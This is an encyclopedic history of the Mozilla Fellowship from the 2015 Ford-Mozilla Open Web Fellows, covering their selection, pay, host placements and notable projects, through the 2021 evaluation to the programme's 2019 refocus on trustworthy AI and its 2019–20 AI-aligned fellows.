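# The Mozilla Fellowship: from the Open Web Fellows of 2015 to trustworthy AI and the 2026 programme

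## The Ford-Mozilla Open Web Fellows, 2015 to 2017

The Mozilla Fellowship pays technologists, researchers and advocates to spend about a year, sometimes longer, on public-interest problems involving the internet and artificial intelligence. The Mozilla Foundation runs it and is a nonprofit that owns the Mozilla Corporation, which makes the Firefox browser. The fellowship has shrunk and changed since 2022 but continues.

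Mozilla's fellowships prioritise the person over the project, while its awards, the other main form of funding, prioritise the project over the team. Many fellows work inside a host organisation, a civil society group that gives them colleagues and problems to work on while the programme pays their stipend. All the fellows of the first three years, the Ford-Mozilla Open Web Fellows, worked this way.

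### From newsrooms to civil society

Mozilla's first fellowships were in journalism. In 2011 it joined the Knight Foundation, an American funder of journalism, in a three-year plan to place 15 fellows in news organisations (Online News Association, *Media, Freedom, and the Web*, 2011). The first five went to Al Jazeera, the BBC, the Boston Globe, the Guardian and Zeit Online. Mozilla asked them to learn the daily rhythm of the newsroom, blog about their work, and release their code so that other newsrooms could use it (*Journalism in the Open*, 2011). The scheme continued beyond the planned three years, and in November 2015 Nieman Lab reported on a fifth class, of seven fellows (*The 2016 Knight-Mozilla fellows will bring their technical skills to newsrooms*, 2015).

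Mozilla acknowledged internally in 2015 that journalism, education and science were not part of its mandate, according to *The Fellowships & Awards Origin Story* (Byrd and Rankin, 2021), the preface to an evaluation that Mozilla commissioned. Meanwhile, the Ford Foundation, a large American funder of social justice work, was looking for a technology company that could help it find technologists for civil society groups.

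The two partners wanted somewhat different things. Staff who spoke to Byrd and Rankin recalled that Ford hoped to reach groups with no connection to technology and persuade them that net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike, mattered to their missions. Mozilla was more interested in the fellows. It wanted to help experts share their knowledge and become leaders of a movement for an open internet, and it wanted other sectors to adopt its practice of working in public.

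In a joint article in the Washington Post in June 2015, they called the shortage a "tech talent crisis". According to an earlier Ford study cited in Mozilla's first-year report on the programme, *Open Web Fellows*, 4% of computer science graduates went to work for the US federal government, compared with about 70% for the private sector.

In March 2015 the Ford Foundation approved $3.39 million for the programme, to run from July 2015 to September 2018. Three cohorts totalling 25 fellows served in roughly that period, so the grant comes to about $135,600 per fellow. That is more than twice the basic stipend, leaving more than half the grant for supplements, travel and running the programme.

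### Choosing six from 553

Applications opened on 30 September 2014. The same day, New America announced in *With Mozilla-Ford Open Web Fellow and New Team Members, OTI Doubles Down* (2014) that its Open Technology Institute would take a fellow. The Ford Foundation named four other hosts in its launch statement: the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Amnesty International, Free Press and Public Knowledge. The Association for Progressive Communications (APC), a network that promotes affordable and open internet access, joined later as the sixth host and was the only one not already among Ford's internet freedom grantees.

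This list did not quite match Ford's stated aim. Free Press, Public Knowledge, the Open Technology Institute and APC already worked on internet or communications policy. Only the ACLU and Amnesty were general rights organisations with technology as one concern among many.

Mozilla received 553 applications from 87 countries by the end of December 2014, although it had not expected much interest in a new programme. The United States (109), Nigeria (62) and India (56) sent the most. Sub-Saharan Africa accounted for 28% of applications and North America for 22%. Selection took five rounds, which Mozilla describes in its first-year report.

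Mozilla staff first read the applications for interest and kept people who gave protecting the open web as a main motive. Mozilla then selected for skill, cutting the field to 80 using each host's outline of the projects it needed help with and the kind of person it was looking for. The hosts read those 80 applications and together picked 25 semi-finalists, judging both technical usefulness and shared values. The semi-finalists had two interviews, one with Mozilla alone and one with Mozilla and the host, so that candidate and host could gauge each other's interest. Mozilla then made six offers, taking into account the hosts' views and how the six would work as a group.

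The programme had six places for 553 applicants, an acceptance rate of about 1.1%. Mozilla controlled the first cut and the final decision. The hosts had the most influence in the middle stage, when they reduced the remaining 80 candidates to 25.

The pay was meant to be competitive with typical nonprofit jobs, if not with large technology companies. Fellows were not employed by Mozilla or their host, and they had to handle their own taxes.

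| Item | Amount (US dollars) |
|---|---|
| Stipend, in ten monthly instalments | 60,000 |
| Housing supplement, depending on family size | 5,000–10,000 |
| Relocation supplement | 2,000–6,000 |
| Health insurance supplement | 3,500–7,000 |
| Childcare supplement | 5,600–13,600 |
| Research and equipment | up to 3,500 |

Fellows also received travel allowances and help with visas. A fellow without children who moved for the post and received the lowest supplements would have had $70,500 for the ten months, while one with a family who received the highest supplements would have had about $100,000. The supplements mattered because the programme recruited worldwide, and a flat $60,000 would have favoured people who were young, single and already living near a host.

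The fellows met in Washington in June 2015 for training in campaigning and dealing with the press. They met again in New York in October, at Mozilla's festival in London in November, and in San Francisco in March 2016. Between meetings they were at their host organisations. They presented their work at Ford's headquarters in May 2016.

### Work inside the hosts

Mozilla placed Paola Villarreal at the ACLU of Massachusetts, Tim Sammut at Amnesty International, Andrea Del Rio at APC, Drew Wilson at Free Press, Gem Barrett at the Open Technology Institute and Tennyson Holloway at Public Knowledge. Much of their work was modest and practical. Del Rio rebuilt APC's digital security kit for human rights workers as a faster site that volunteers could translate easily. Barrett worked on a map that let people in Seattle measure their broadband, and wrote a tool for drafting codes of conduct for online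 communities. Wilson built the website for a campaign to make internet policy an issue in the 2016 US election. Holloway advised Public Knowledge's lawyers and made a service that texted subscribers how their legislators had voted.

Villarreal's placement became the best known. She was a self-taught programmer from Mexico City, and her main project, Data for Justice, used records from the Boston Police Department and other sources to examine stop-and-frisk searches and drug arrests. She built an interactive map that compared police action in white and minority neighbourhoods, and wrote its software as open source so that groups in other cities could use it with their own data. Kade Crockford, who directed the ACLU chapter's technology programme, told the Harvard Gazette, in *Sifting data, seeking justice* (2017), that she hoped organisers and politicians would use the data to ask why police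 were not arresting white people who used or sold drugs. The map could not answer that question, and the Gazette wrote that it "doesn't tell a complete story". The project has lasted, and the ACLU of Massachusetts' *Data for Justice* site now has six interactive tools, 12 reports and 13 data sets.

Her other work at the ACLU had larger consequences. Annie Dookhan, a chemist at a Massachusetts state laboratory, had faked drug tests for years, and the ACLU had been in court since January 2014 asking for the dismissal of every conviction that rested on her work. In 2015 the state's highest court refused to deal with the cases in bulk. But the litigation produced court data on drug cases across the state and then, in May 2016, district attorneys' lists of 24,483 Dookhan cases that had ended badly for the defendant. The records came from many offices in incompatible formats. In *Justice by the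 numbers*, a Ford Foundation film about the case, Villarreal recalls spending three weeks cleaning them into a single database, which left about a week and a half before the deadline.

The database let the ACLU describe the cases as a group for the first time. About 62% of the drug dispositions were for possession alone. In a sworn statement to the court, *Affidavit of Paola Villarreal*, Villarreal (2016) showed that prosecutors had brought 22,194 of the cases, or 91%, in district court, where they take less serious charges. She also checked whether the problem was shrinking by itself. She found that new outcomes after the scandal broke had cleared the defendant of every drug charge in only 92 of the 24,483 cases, leaving 24,391.

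The court again declined to throw out all the convictions at once, but it set up a new three-phase procedure for working through them, according to Justia's summary of *Bridgeman v. District Attorney for the Suffolk District*. The court's opinion cited Villarreal by name for the possession figure. In April 2017 prosecutors dropped 21,587 cases.

Ford presents this as a result of the fellowship, which is only partly fair. The court data reached the parties in February 2016, while Villarreal was still an Open Web Fellow. The district attorneys' lists did not arrive until May, the month the fellowship ended, and she filed her two statements in June and August as a data science fellow of the ACLU itself. The fellowship brought a programmer to the ACLU's Boston office just before the lawyers needed one, and the ACLU then kept her on for the decisive analysis. It also kept the post of technology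 fellow, and her successor, Eledroos (2018), spent his first day there going through thousands of court records to count the dismissals.

Sammut was a network security engineer. According to MozillaWiki, his assignment at Amnesty was to work on tools and policies to protect human rights workers from targeted attacks online. He helped Amnesty try out GlobaLeaks, open source software for submitting sensitive information more safely. In March 2016 he published the Secure Communications Framework, which he wrote for researchers who know a country or a subject well but cannot tell which digital tools are safe enough for their work.

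The framework is a grid. The horizontal axis sorts information by the harm its disclosure would do, in four steps: public material; material whose release would do limited damage to the research or the organisation; material that would do them serious damage but harm individuals only slightly; and material that could seriously harm a person. The vertical axis sorts likely adversaries in three steps, from individuals and interest groups, through governments and companies, to highly capable opponents who are determined to get in. The square where the two meet is green for low risk, blue for moderate precautions, orange for stronger security, or red if the researcher should get expert help.

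The grid does not choose an app for its users, and Sammut told them to adapt it to their own circumstances. That may be why it has stayed useful longer than most security advice. Jean Dinco and her co-authors still taught it in 2025, in the *Digital security primer for human rights activists*. Their example is an imaginary organiser in the Philippines who holds messages from whistleblowers and footage of abuses, which puts him in the red part of the grid.

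### What went wrong, and the second cohort

Mozilla based its first-year report on interviews with fellows and hosts, its managers' reflections and the application data. The people who ran the programme wrote the report, but it is fairly candid. Mozilla admits that it looked for individualists who push against institutions and then made each of them follow two sets of rules, the fellowship's and the host's. Fellows wanted to build things quickly, while hosts preferred to analyse and plan. Mozilla's answer, that each side should move towards the middle, was vague. It was more concrete about isolation, arguing that a single outsider does not change an organisation, so fellows needed a network behind them and hosts needed stronger ties with one another. Mozilla also regretted that the opening week had left no time for the fellows to build something together. Three of them, Del Rio, Holloway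 and Wilson, later started a podcast on their own initiative.

The Ford Foundation identified an earlier failure. Fellows and hosts often had different ideas of what the fellowship was for, especially where the host had never worked with a technologist. Two months of misunderstanding would use up a fifth of a ten-month placement. Ford's aim made this difficulty likely, because the groups it hoped to reach were those without technologists.

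Ford described three changes for 2016. Each fellow and host would spend more time at the start agreeing on goals and what would count as success. The programme would define how fellows should divide their time between the host's work and projects with other fellows. The hosts would meet for two days before the fellows arrived, so they could learn each other's priorities and later turn to each other for help.

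The way of finding hosts changed too. For the first year the partners had drawn almost entirely on Ford's grantees; for the second, Mozilla put out an open call, which closed in October 2015. None of the six original hosts appeared in the new list. On 1 August 2016 Mozilla (2016) introduced eight fellows from five continents:

- Steffania Paola Costa di Albanez, at Derechos Digitales in Santiago
- Éireann Leverett, at Privacy International in London
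- Jennifer Helsby, at the Freedom of the Press Foundation in San Francisco, to improve SecureDrop, a system for anonymous whistleblowing
- Etienne Maynier, at Citizen Lab in Toronto, to study internet filtering and malware attacks
- Siddharth Rao, at European Digital Rights, an association of civil rights groups
- Matt Mitchell, at ColorOfChange, an American civil rights organisation
- Suchana Seth, at Data & Society in New York, to help data scientists make better use of anonymised data
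- Berhan Taye, whose host the announcement omitted; the one remaining place was at the Centre for Intellectual Property and Information Technology Law in Nairobi

The stipend stayed at $60,000 for ten months, according to the notice for the Toronto post in the UNC Center for Media Law and Policy's *2016 Citizen Lab Fellowship Opportunities*. Four of the six hosts in 2015 were American groups working mainly on American law and policy, while the 2016 hosts included organisations in Kenya, Chile, Canada and Europe.

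### The third cohort

For 2017 the programme kept some of its hosts for the first time. Data & Society's *Ford-Mozilla Open Web Fellowships* (2017) notice, which invited applications until 21 May, listed five returning "anchor" organisations and seven new ones. Privacy International was among the five but did not appear in the final list, which left Citizen Lab, Data & Society, Derechos Digitales and the Freedom of the Press Foundation. The return of half the 2016 hosts is mild evidence that they had found the placements worthwhile, and it meant that four of the new fellows joined organisations that had hosted a fellow before.

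The seven new organisations came closer to Ford's original idea. They included Human Rights Watch, the Brooklyn Public Library and the anti-harassment campaign Hollaback!, none of which was an internet policy group. The other four were Bits of Freedom, Majal, MPower Change and Research ICT Africa. The year's projects included privacy lessons for library patrons and technical remedies for online harassment.

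In September, Mozilla (2017) described the eleven new fellows as its largest cohort yet, chosen from close to 300 applicants; in a second announcement, Mozilla (2017) put the number above 300. Either way, nearly 4% of applicants were accepted, a higher share than in 2015, because the number of places had almost doubled while applications had fallen by nearly half. Mozilla introduced the eleven alongside new fellows in science and media, since Open Web was now one of several fellowship tracks. The Ford Foundation continued to fund it, approving a further $1.5 million in March 2018 for July 2018 to January 2020.

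## New tracks and how they worked, 2015 to 2020

By 2017 the Open Web Fellows were part of a larger programme. Mozilla had started a fellowship for scientists in 2015, and in 2017 it added one for tech policy experts and a small one for media makers. From 2018 it also asked experienced fellows to guide whole programmes. The tracks differed most in who paid for them and where the fellows worked.

### Science, Tech Policy and Media

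The Science track began in 2015 with a two-year, $1.7 million grant from the Helmsley Charitable Trust, an American foundation that had just started to fund collaboration and reproducibility in biomedical research. The fellowship was for early-career researchers, who stayed at their own institutions and so, unlike the Open Web Fellows, already knew the places they were trying to change. Mozilla (2015) wanted them to persuade and train their colleagues to share data and code. The call, quoted in Simply Statistics (2015), offered $60,000 over ten months, the same as the Open Web Fellows received.

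Very few applicants got in. Mozilla took four fellows in the first year (Mozilla, 2015). It reports that in 2016 it received 483 submissions, reviewed them blind, looked closely at about 138 and again chose four. In 2017, with money from the Siegel Family Endowment, it had 1,090 applications for two places. That was one place for every 545 applications, compared with about one for every 27 at Open Web that year. One of the two fellows was Amel Ghouila, a bioinformatician at the Institut Pasteur de Tunis, who used the year to develop open-source guidelines and resources for biomedical research across Africa.

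The Tech Policy track started in June 2017, five months after Barack Obama left office. According to *The Evolution of the F&A Funding Strategy* (Byrd and Rankin, 2021), Mozilla wanted to bring people who had left with his administration into civil society work. In its own outline of the track, Mozilla described the candidates more broadly, as experts leaving government in the United States and elsewhere, and named no outside funder. The first ten fellows included Gigi Sohn, Alan Davidson, Linet Kwamboka and Terah Lyons, according to the Benton Institute's *Mozilla's new tech policy fellowship brings together leading experts*. They worked independently for a year and chose their own subjects and what to produce, with help from Mozilla's policy and advocacy staff. Amba Kak, a fellow in New Delhi, studied what other countries could learn from India's efforts to protect net neutrality and online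 privacy.

This reversed the purpose of the Open Web placements. A staff member told Byrd and Rankin that Mozilla had previously used technologists to help civil society and was now using people with a policy background to help technologists understand how governments make policy.

The Media track was small and seems to have been brief. In September 2017 Mozilla named two Media fellows, Hang Do Thi Duc and Joana Varon, in partnership with the Open Society Foundation. Do Thi Duc had made Data Selfie, a browser extension that used people's own Facebook activity to show them how data mining works. Varon ran Coding Rights, a women-led organisation that examines how technology reinforces inequalities of power. They were to work with the other fellows and explain threats to the open internet to the public. Mozilla's *Seeking Fellows for a Better Internet* (2018), which invited applications for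 the following year, had no category for media makers. By then Mozilla was also running the Creative Media Awards, which paid for art about AI and would have suited many of the same people.

### Fellows in residence

Senior fellows, whom Mozilla also called fellows in residence, were already well known in their fields. They helped staff understand a subject, advised on what to fund and, in some programmes, chose and supported fellows earlier in their careers. Byrd and Rankin list three programmes that senior fellows guided: Responsible Computer Science from 2018, Open Internet Engineering from 2019 and the Data Futures Lab from 2020.

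Kathy Pham, a computer scientist and founding member of the United States Digital Service, ran Responsible Computer Science with a Mozilla programme officer. The programme offered up to $3.5 million in prizes for ways to teach ethics in undergraduate computer science. Mozilla's partners were the Omidyar Network, Craig Newmark Philanthropies and Schmidt Futures, and there were 17 winners, according to the Mozilla Foundation. At the University at Buffalo, Atri Rudra and Matthew Hertz planned teaching for each year of a four-year degree, including a first-year seminar on how the internet works and a third-year course on the ethics of machine learning.

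Open Internet Engineering was a separate fellowship track. Its fellows spent 12 months attached to either the Network Startup Resource Center or the Internet Society, each pursuing an objective close to the host's aims. The track was meant to prepare them to build the internet in their own regions.

### The 25 fellows of 2018–19

The cohort that began on 1 September 2018 included the main tracks. Mozilla had advertised for three kinds of people and introduced the 25 it chose in a single list (Mozilla, 2018). The list marked 11 as Ford-Mozilla fellows but did not sort the other 14 by track, so the smaller counts below are based on the subject of each project.

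| Profile | Place of work | Fellows | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open web activists | A host organisation | 11 | Gabriela Ivens, at WITNESS, on the safe and ethical use of video to document human rights violations |
| Scientists and researchers | Their own research institution | About 6 | Daniela Saderi, on PREreview, a platform where scientists review preprints together |
| Tech policy professionals | Usually independent | About 7 | Chukwuyere Izuogu, on net neutrality and competition in Nigeria |

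Pham was the twenty-fifth. The tech policy group worked on varied subjects. David Gehring worked on the economics of online news, and Camille François studied disinformation campaigns around elections.

Seven earlier fellows were still working alongside the new ones, and some had duties close to those of staff. Renée DiResta worked with a Mozilla team on misinformation. Steve Song helped Mozilla plan its long-term role in connecting people without internet access. Meghan McDermott had been working at Mozilla since 2015 when she became a fellow. Arrangements like these gave Mozilla expertise it lacked in-house, although some staff later thought it relied too much on fellows for this.

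### One department and three funding models

Mozilla made grants before it had fellows, but after the first Open Web cohort it considered ending grants to organisations and funding only individuals. According to the origin story on the Mozilla Foundation's site, some staff and funders objected because they wanted to keep a way to fund projects that need several people or a changing team. The question became urgent in 2017, when Mozilla's first grant programme, the Hive Learning Networks, ended. These were city-wide groups of educators in New York, Chicago and Toronto. One staff member remembered "a real sort of crisis moment" over whether awards would continue.

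In 2017 Mozilla put its fellowships and awards teams under one director, as part of a reorganisation around "internet health", its term for the aim of an open, private, inclusive and decentralised internet. The two teams never fully merged in practice. Four years later, many staff still saw fellowships and awards as parallel paths, according to *Key Opportunities* (Byrd and Rankin, 2021), and one idea under discussion was to ask whether the teams belonged together. The best argument for keeping them together was Responsible Computer Science, an awards programme that a fellow helped to run.

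Mozilla funded fellows in three ways. It paid embedded fellows to work inside a host organisation, independent fellows to carry out their own projects, and senior fellows to lead. The independent model grew around 2017, when Mozilla began to see the fellowship mainly as a way to develop leaders. The model attracted strong applicants, but staff told Byrd and Rankin that Mozilla lost sight of the programme's purpose. Many independent fellows were researchers, and good research did not necessarily advance a movement, especially when the researcher had no organisation to build on it.

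### Selection and pay

Applicants to the main tracks used the same online system. In 2018 they had until 20 April to apply, and Mozilla (2018) promised interview invitations by 20 May and final answers by 1 July. By the 2020–21 round, applicants submitted a registration form and a full proposal, both in English, and reviewers assessed both.

A panel of Mozilla staff, partner organisations and specialists read the applications. Mozilla then interviewed candidates, checked references and, for tracks with hosts, arranged interviews between candidates and host organisations. No degree was necessary. The Mozilla Foundation's *Fellowships Frequently Asked Questions* sets out six criteria:

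- Mission: a record of success in the field, a commitment to stay in it after the fellowship, and aims that fit Mozilla's
- Collaboration: a project that would gain from other people's advice, and a willingness to work in the open
- Impact: significant change with measurable results
- Leverage: an understanding of how one project can change a wider system
- Initiative: the ability to manage time and money with little supervision
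- Communication: a readiness to argue in public and explain technology to a broad audience

Technical skill is not on the list, although applicants had to be experts in their own area. Mozilla also defined impact as an effect "beyond academia", so scientists needed more than good papers.

Fellows had to release their code and any non-confidential content under an open licence, which they chose in consultation with Mozilla. They also had to write publicly about their work, attend events and weekly calls, and meet their programme officer regularly.

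Mozilla had replaced the flat stipend of 2015 with pay that depended on the track, the fellow's location and whether the post was full-time. Full-time fellows could receive supplements for health care, childcare, equipment and learning, and all fellows received money for travel and project costs. They still paid their own taxes, and Mozilla sometimes had to withhold up to 30% of payments for work done in the United States. The first Open Web Fellows had received relocation money and help with visas, but the Mozilla Foundation's *What We Fund*, an undated guide for hosts, rules out both for fellows who want to move closer to their host.

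Fellowships ending in 2019 paid an average of $117,000 in stipend and supplements, according to the Mozilla Foundation, with a range from $30,000 to more than $150,000. That average exceeded the 2015 maximum of about $100,000. Longer terms probably explain part of the rise, because fellows outside the yearly cohorts stayed for 12 to 24 months or more. The average award in 2019 was $63,000, and it often had to support a team.

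Mozilla opened the 2018–19 round "with $1.2 million in support", which is $48,000 for each of the 25 fellows. At the average of $117,000 each, they would have cost about $2.9 million, so the $1.2 million was probably only part of the budget. Ford's separate grant for embedded fellows may have covered much of the rest.

### The 2021 evaluation

In November 2020 Mozilla commissioned Simply Secure, a design research organisation now called Superbloom, to evaluate its fellowships and awards from the start of 2016 to mid-2020. The following summer Mozilla hired two consultants, Ayana Byrd and Kenrya Rankin, to add a history and an account of the programme's impact. It published the results on 4 October 2021. The Ford Foundation, which had financed the Open Web track from the beginning, paid for the work through a core support grant, as the Mozilla Foundation's *Evaluation Roadmap* acknowledges.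 Simply Secure's part of the evaluation is often blunt, even though the organisation had worked with Mozilla on other projects and its executive director had mentored a 2016 fellow.

Simply Secure collected 84 survey responses: 62 from current and former fellows and award winners, 15 from the wider Mozilla community and seven from hosts. Mozilla lists 49 host organisations, so seven responses are weak evidence about hosts. Simply Secure also held 47 anonymous interviews, 32 of them with people in North America, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Evaluation Process* (2021). Byrd and Rankin count 52 interviews in the whole evaluation. The other five may be interviews they held themselves, although the groups listed under the original 47 also add up to 52, which suggests that some people belonged to two groups.

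Mozilla wanted to know whether embedded fellows achieved more than independent ones, and whether some tracks worked better than others. The Mozilla Foundation's *Participant Experience* (2021) reports that the sample was too small to tell. Simply Secure found that people from different tracks described similar benefits and problems, and argued that Mozilla should treat the tracks as one programme, but similar experiences do not show that the tracks had similar effects.

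#### Careers and the end of funding

Fellows valued time and money most, because many could not otherwise have worked on their projects full-time. Many called the experience life-changing. The Mozilla Foundation's *Program Support* (2021) reports that 61.3% of surveyed fellows and award winners said connections with other participants had been critical to their work, while 35.5% said the same of mentorship and media contacts. Mozilla's name also helped participants, who told evaluators that people answered emails from a Mozilla address, according to the foundation's *External Perceptions of Mozilla*.

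Byrd and Rankin conclude that the programme turned technologists into leaders. By 2021 Terah Lyons was running the Partnership on AI, Amba Kak directed global policy at the AI Now Institute, and Sarah Aoun was chief technology officer of the Open Technology Fund. But the evaluation had no comparison group. Mozilla picked its fellows from hundreds of applicants partly for their record of success, and many would have done well anyway.

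The impact narrative also overstates its best-known case. It credits Paola Villarreal's map of policing in Boston with helping to free 22,000 people "across the United States". The convictions were from the Dookhan cases in Massachusetts, and Villarreal contributed to those cases through her database, not the map.

Many participants described the end of their funding as a "cliff". Ten months was too short for some projects, and fellows said they had to start looking for their next job about six months before the end. The Mozilla Foundation's *Program Structure* (2021) reports that participants thought two years might work better, one for building and one for refining. Hanan Elmasu, who became director of fellowships and awards in August 2020, replied that Mozilla was designing an alumni programme, which could help with contacts and support but would not lengthen the fellowship.

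#### Strategy and growth

The most serious criticism concerned strategy. When the evaluators asked staff what the programme was for, the answers ranged from training leaders to solving hard technical problems. Byrd and Rankin (2021), in *Executive Summary*, count three strategic visions in the period. For about 40% of that time, the programme had neither a vice president nor a director, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Internal Mozilla Structures and Strategy*. Outside funders paid for individual programmes, so their priorities often came first, and staff worked separately on whatever each funder supported.

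Some staff said that for many years the only internal measure seemed to be having more fellows each year. Mozilla could meet that target without knowing whether any of the fellows had changed anything. Several fellows also did not know what Mozilla would count as a successful project, and one asked, "Do they like my project?"

There were complaints of favouritism too, especially towards senior fellows. Executives sometimes asked for particular people to be appointed, and other fellows wondered what the senior fellows did. Some felt they had to approach executives directly to be noticed.

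J. Bob Alotta, who joined as vice president of global programs in November 2019, largely accepted the criticism of strategy. Alotta described Mozilla in those years as "a tech company figuring out how to be a foundation" in an interview with Byrd and Rankin (2021), in *Management Response*. The new managers planned to connect every fellowship to the foundation's goals and to treat all fellows as one cohort, whatever their track. They also promised more technical expertise on the team and a communications officer. Alotta arrived in the last months of the period the evaluation covered, and Elmasu after it ended, so they could accept the criticisms without admitting much fault of their own.

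#### Fellows outside the United States

Some participants, especially from Africa, Asia and Latin America, found the programme too American. Mozilla had not explained visas, taxes and employment status clearly, and its arrangements for health care and travel were based on American conditions. Some fellows had trouble because Mozilla expected them to use personal credit cards. A 2018 fellow recalled that a colleague from Nigeria could not get a visa for a conference, so the rest of the cohort never met him. Fellows suggested meeting in Africa, but the events stayed in the United States and Europe.

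According to the Mozilla Foundation's *Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion (DEI) and Global Operations* (2021), Mozilla had fixed many of the practical problems by 2021. Fellows in the newer Tech and Society track, all based in the Global South, reported fewer of them. Alotta promised a diversity strategy for all programmes and said that even the language of diversity, equity and inclusion was "very North American".

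#### Roles inside host organisations

When fellow and host agreed on their goals, the host gained technical skills and the fellow learned how civil society works. One host said its fellow had arrived as a developer and become "an advocate and a developer". But Mozilla, hosts and fellows often had no shared understanding of the job. Some hosts treated fellows as ordinary staff and left them little time for their projects. Others assumed that a Mozilla fellow was an expert who needed no guidance, which left the fellow isolated. Stipends could be much higher than the salaries of the host's employees, and some hosts gave fellows more work because of this. The Mozilla Foundation's *Host Organizations* (2021) notes that Mozilla had largely dealt with the pay problem, but raises the question of who owned and maintained a fellow's code after the fellowship.

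The changes Ford announced for 2016 had evidently not ended the confusion over roles. Simply Secure recommended a written working agreement and a job description for each embedded fellow. In the published interview, neither Alotta nor Elmasu committed to these recommendations. Alotta instead asked how Mozilla should support fellows in organisations that did not work mainly on internet issues.

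## The turn to trustworthy AI, 2019 to 2023

In 2019 Mozilla made trustworthy AI the common goal of its fellowships, awards and campaigns. It wanted AI in consumer technology to leave people in control, and companies to answer for the harm their systems caused. Within months the goal affected which fellows and hosts Mozilla looked for. Spending fell as the programme narrowed, and most of the programme stopped for nearly a year from November 2020. In 2021 evaluators criticised Mozilla for funding fellows without a clear purpose, although it had already chosen trustworthy AI as that purpose.

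### Why Mozilla chose AI

Mozilla's staff drafted five to ten possible goals in the third quarter of 2018, according to Mozilla's archive of the decision. They asked partners and attendees at its annual festival to comment, and the executives took a recommendation to the board on 15 November. Mark Surman, the foundation's executive director, wrote in 2019 that they had considered a more ethical advertising economy, online harassment and the rush to use biometrics. They chose "better machine decision making" but soon replaced the phrase.

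Mozilla expected AI to shape the internet as the web had shaped computing when Mozilla began in 1998, but it knew it could do little about AI by writing code. It had Deep Speech, a speech recognition project, and Common Voice, an open collection of recorded speech, but Surman called its work on AI technology "modest". Mozilla used fellowships and campaigns to work through allies instead.

The goal was very broad at first. The options Surman considered included helping people question or opt out of automated decisions, acting as a watchdog over companies, opening up software and training data, and concentrating on Europe. In April 2019 Mozilla limited itself to consumer technology. By May, according to its wiki, it had a shortlist of accountability, agency, rights and open source. In July the board agreed on agency and accountability, Surman reported the following month in *Digging Deeper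 on ‘Trustworthy AI’*. Open source was not on the final list, which is a little surprising for Mozilla, although it continued to treat openness as part of agency.

Mozilla planned to devote about 60% of its "movement building" resources to the goal over the next few years. "Movement building" was its name for much of its work outside Firefox, including fellowships.

### The theory of change and the white paper

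Mozilla spent 2019 working out a theory of change, a map of the steps that might lead to its goal. Under agency, designers would consider privacy, transparency and human well-being from the start. Under accountability, companies would face consequences when their AI discriminated, abused data or made people unsafe. The Mozilla Foundation's *Introduction to the Theory of Change* has four medium-term outcomes:

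- People who build AI increasingly use trustworthy guidelines and technologies.
- Early adopters take up trustworthy AI products and services.
- Consumers choose trustworthy products when they can, and demand them when they cannot.
- Authorities use new and existing laws to make AI more trustworthy.

In *Mozilla's Theory of Change*, the Mozilla Foundation listed smaller steps toward each outcome. For industry, these were better working practices, demand for engineers trained in trustworthy AI, a role in design for people whom technology companies had shut out, and more investment and procurement.

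Mozilla modelled its approach on its own history. In the early 2000s regulators restrained Microsoft, open source developers built Firefox, web developers adopted common standards and consumers switched browsers. Mozilla argued that AI would likewise need progress in all these areas. The comparison is useful but flattering, because Mozilla had a browser that people could switch to. In AI it mostly funded and encouraged other people, and it acknowledged that no single organisation could do all the work.

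Mozilla published the theory in a white paper, *Creating Trustworthy AI*, as a draft in May 2020 and in final form that December. Mozilla described the paper as closer to an action plan than to traditional research. It covered eight problems, including bias, privacy, security and the concentration of power in a few large companies, and recommended code to write, projects to fund and laws to pass. Digital rights groups in Poland, American civil rights activists and European policymakers were among those who commented on the draft. In response, Mozilla sharpened its definitions of "AI" and "consumer technology" and gave racial justice more prominence.

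The fellowships began to change more than a year before the draft appeared. In its call for 2019–20 fellows, which closed on 8 April 2019, Mozilla said it was "particularly interested" in people whose expertise matched the new goal. Its examples were research into how disinformation spreads on Facebook, a tool to find blind spots in cancer-detecting algorithms, and a campaign for a digital bill of rights against invasive facial recognition. Mozilla still advertised for open web activists, tech policy professionals and scientists, as it had the year before.

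### The Open Web fellows of 2019–20

Mozilla chose hosts more deliberately. For 2019, Surman planned to focus the hosted fellowships heavily on AI in consumer technology and use them to find allies and build a loose coalition among the hosts. The Mozilla Foundation named ten Open Web fellows and described all their hosts as aligned with the AI goal. The Ford Foundation still supported the track, and the Siegel Family Endowment, which had earlier paid for science fellows, began supporting it too.

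| Fellow | Host | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Amelia Winger-Bearskin | MIT Co-Creation Studio | A rubric for the ethical dependencies of software |
| Anouk Ruhaak | AlgorithmWatch | A platform for donating data |
| Aurum Linh | Digital Freedom Fund | Litigation over machine learning and human rights |
| Daniel Leufer | Access Now | Myths about AI |
| Emmi Bevensee | Anti-Defamation League | Tools against online fascism and disinformation |
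| Francesco Lapenta | DataEthics | Accountable AI in financial technology |
| Harriet Kingaby | Consumers International | Unintended effects of AI in advertising |
| Leil Zahra Mortada | WITNESS | Removal of online content from North Africa and West Asia |
| Narrira Lemos de Souza | Derechos Digitales | Misinformation and online targeting in Latin America |
| Petra Molnar | European Digital Rights | AI, biometrics and surveillance in migration |

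WITNESS, Derechos Digitales and European Digital Rights had hosted fellows before, so Mozilla kept some of its partners under the new goal. The fellows' backgrounds changed more. In 2015 Mozilla had mainly sent programmers to organisations that needed technical help. The new fellows included Leufer, a philosopher; Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist; and Mortada, a filmmaker and researcher. Lapenta, who joined DataEthics, was a professor in Rome and technical editor of an engineering standard for AI agents that handle personal data.

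Only six of the ten project descriptions mention AI, algorithms or automated decisions. The other four, by Winger-Bearskin, Ruhaak, Bevensee and Mortada, cover questions that affect AI, such as who controls data and how platforms treat speech, but much the same projects could have fit Mozilla's older aim of internet health.

Leufer asked civil society groups which misconceptions about AI did the most damage, then made a website, AIMyths.org, to correct them. According to the Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Fellowship and Awards News and Updates*, the site featured in press coverage in several countries after the Guardian printed an opinion piece written by the language model GPT-3. Kingaby published a report on AI and advertising from the consumer's point of view. In November 2020, Molnar took part in the launch of the Migration and Technology Monitor.

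Ruhaak's work was the most closely connected to the theory of change. In a data trust, trustees look after data on behalf of the people it concerns and decide who may use it. Surman had suggested in 2019 that governments might require such trusts, as one way to give people more control and encourage better AI products, and in 2020 Mozilla made data stewardship a priority, with a target of ten awards or fellowships. Ruhaak went to AlgorithmWatch to explore a platform through which people could donate their data. The Mozilla Foundation reported that Ruhaak later published a study there of data trusts in Germany and under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. The placement led to further work on the subject, and by 2022 Ruhaak was a senior fellow at Mozilla's Data Futures Lab, which supports new ways of governing data.

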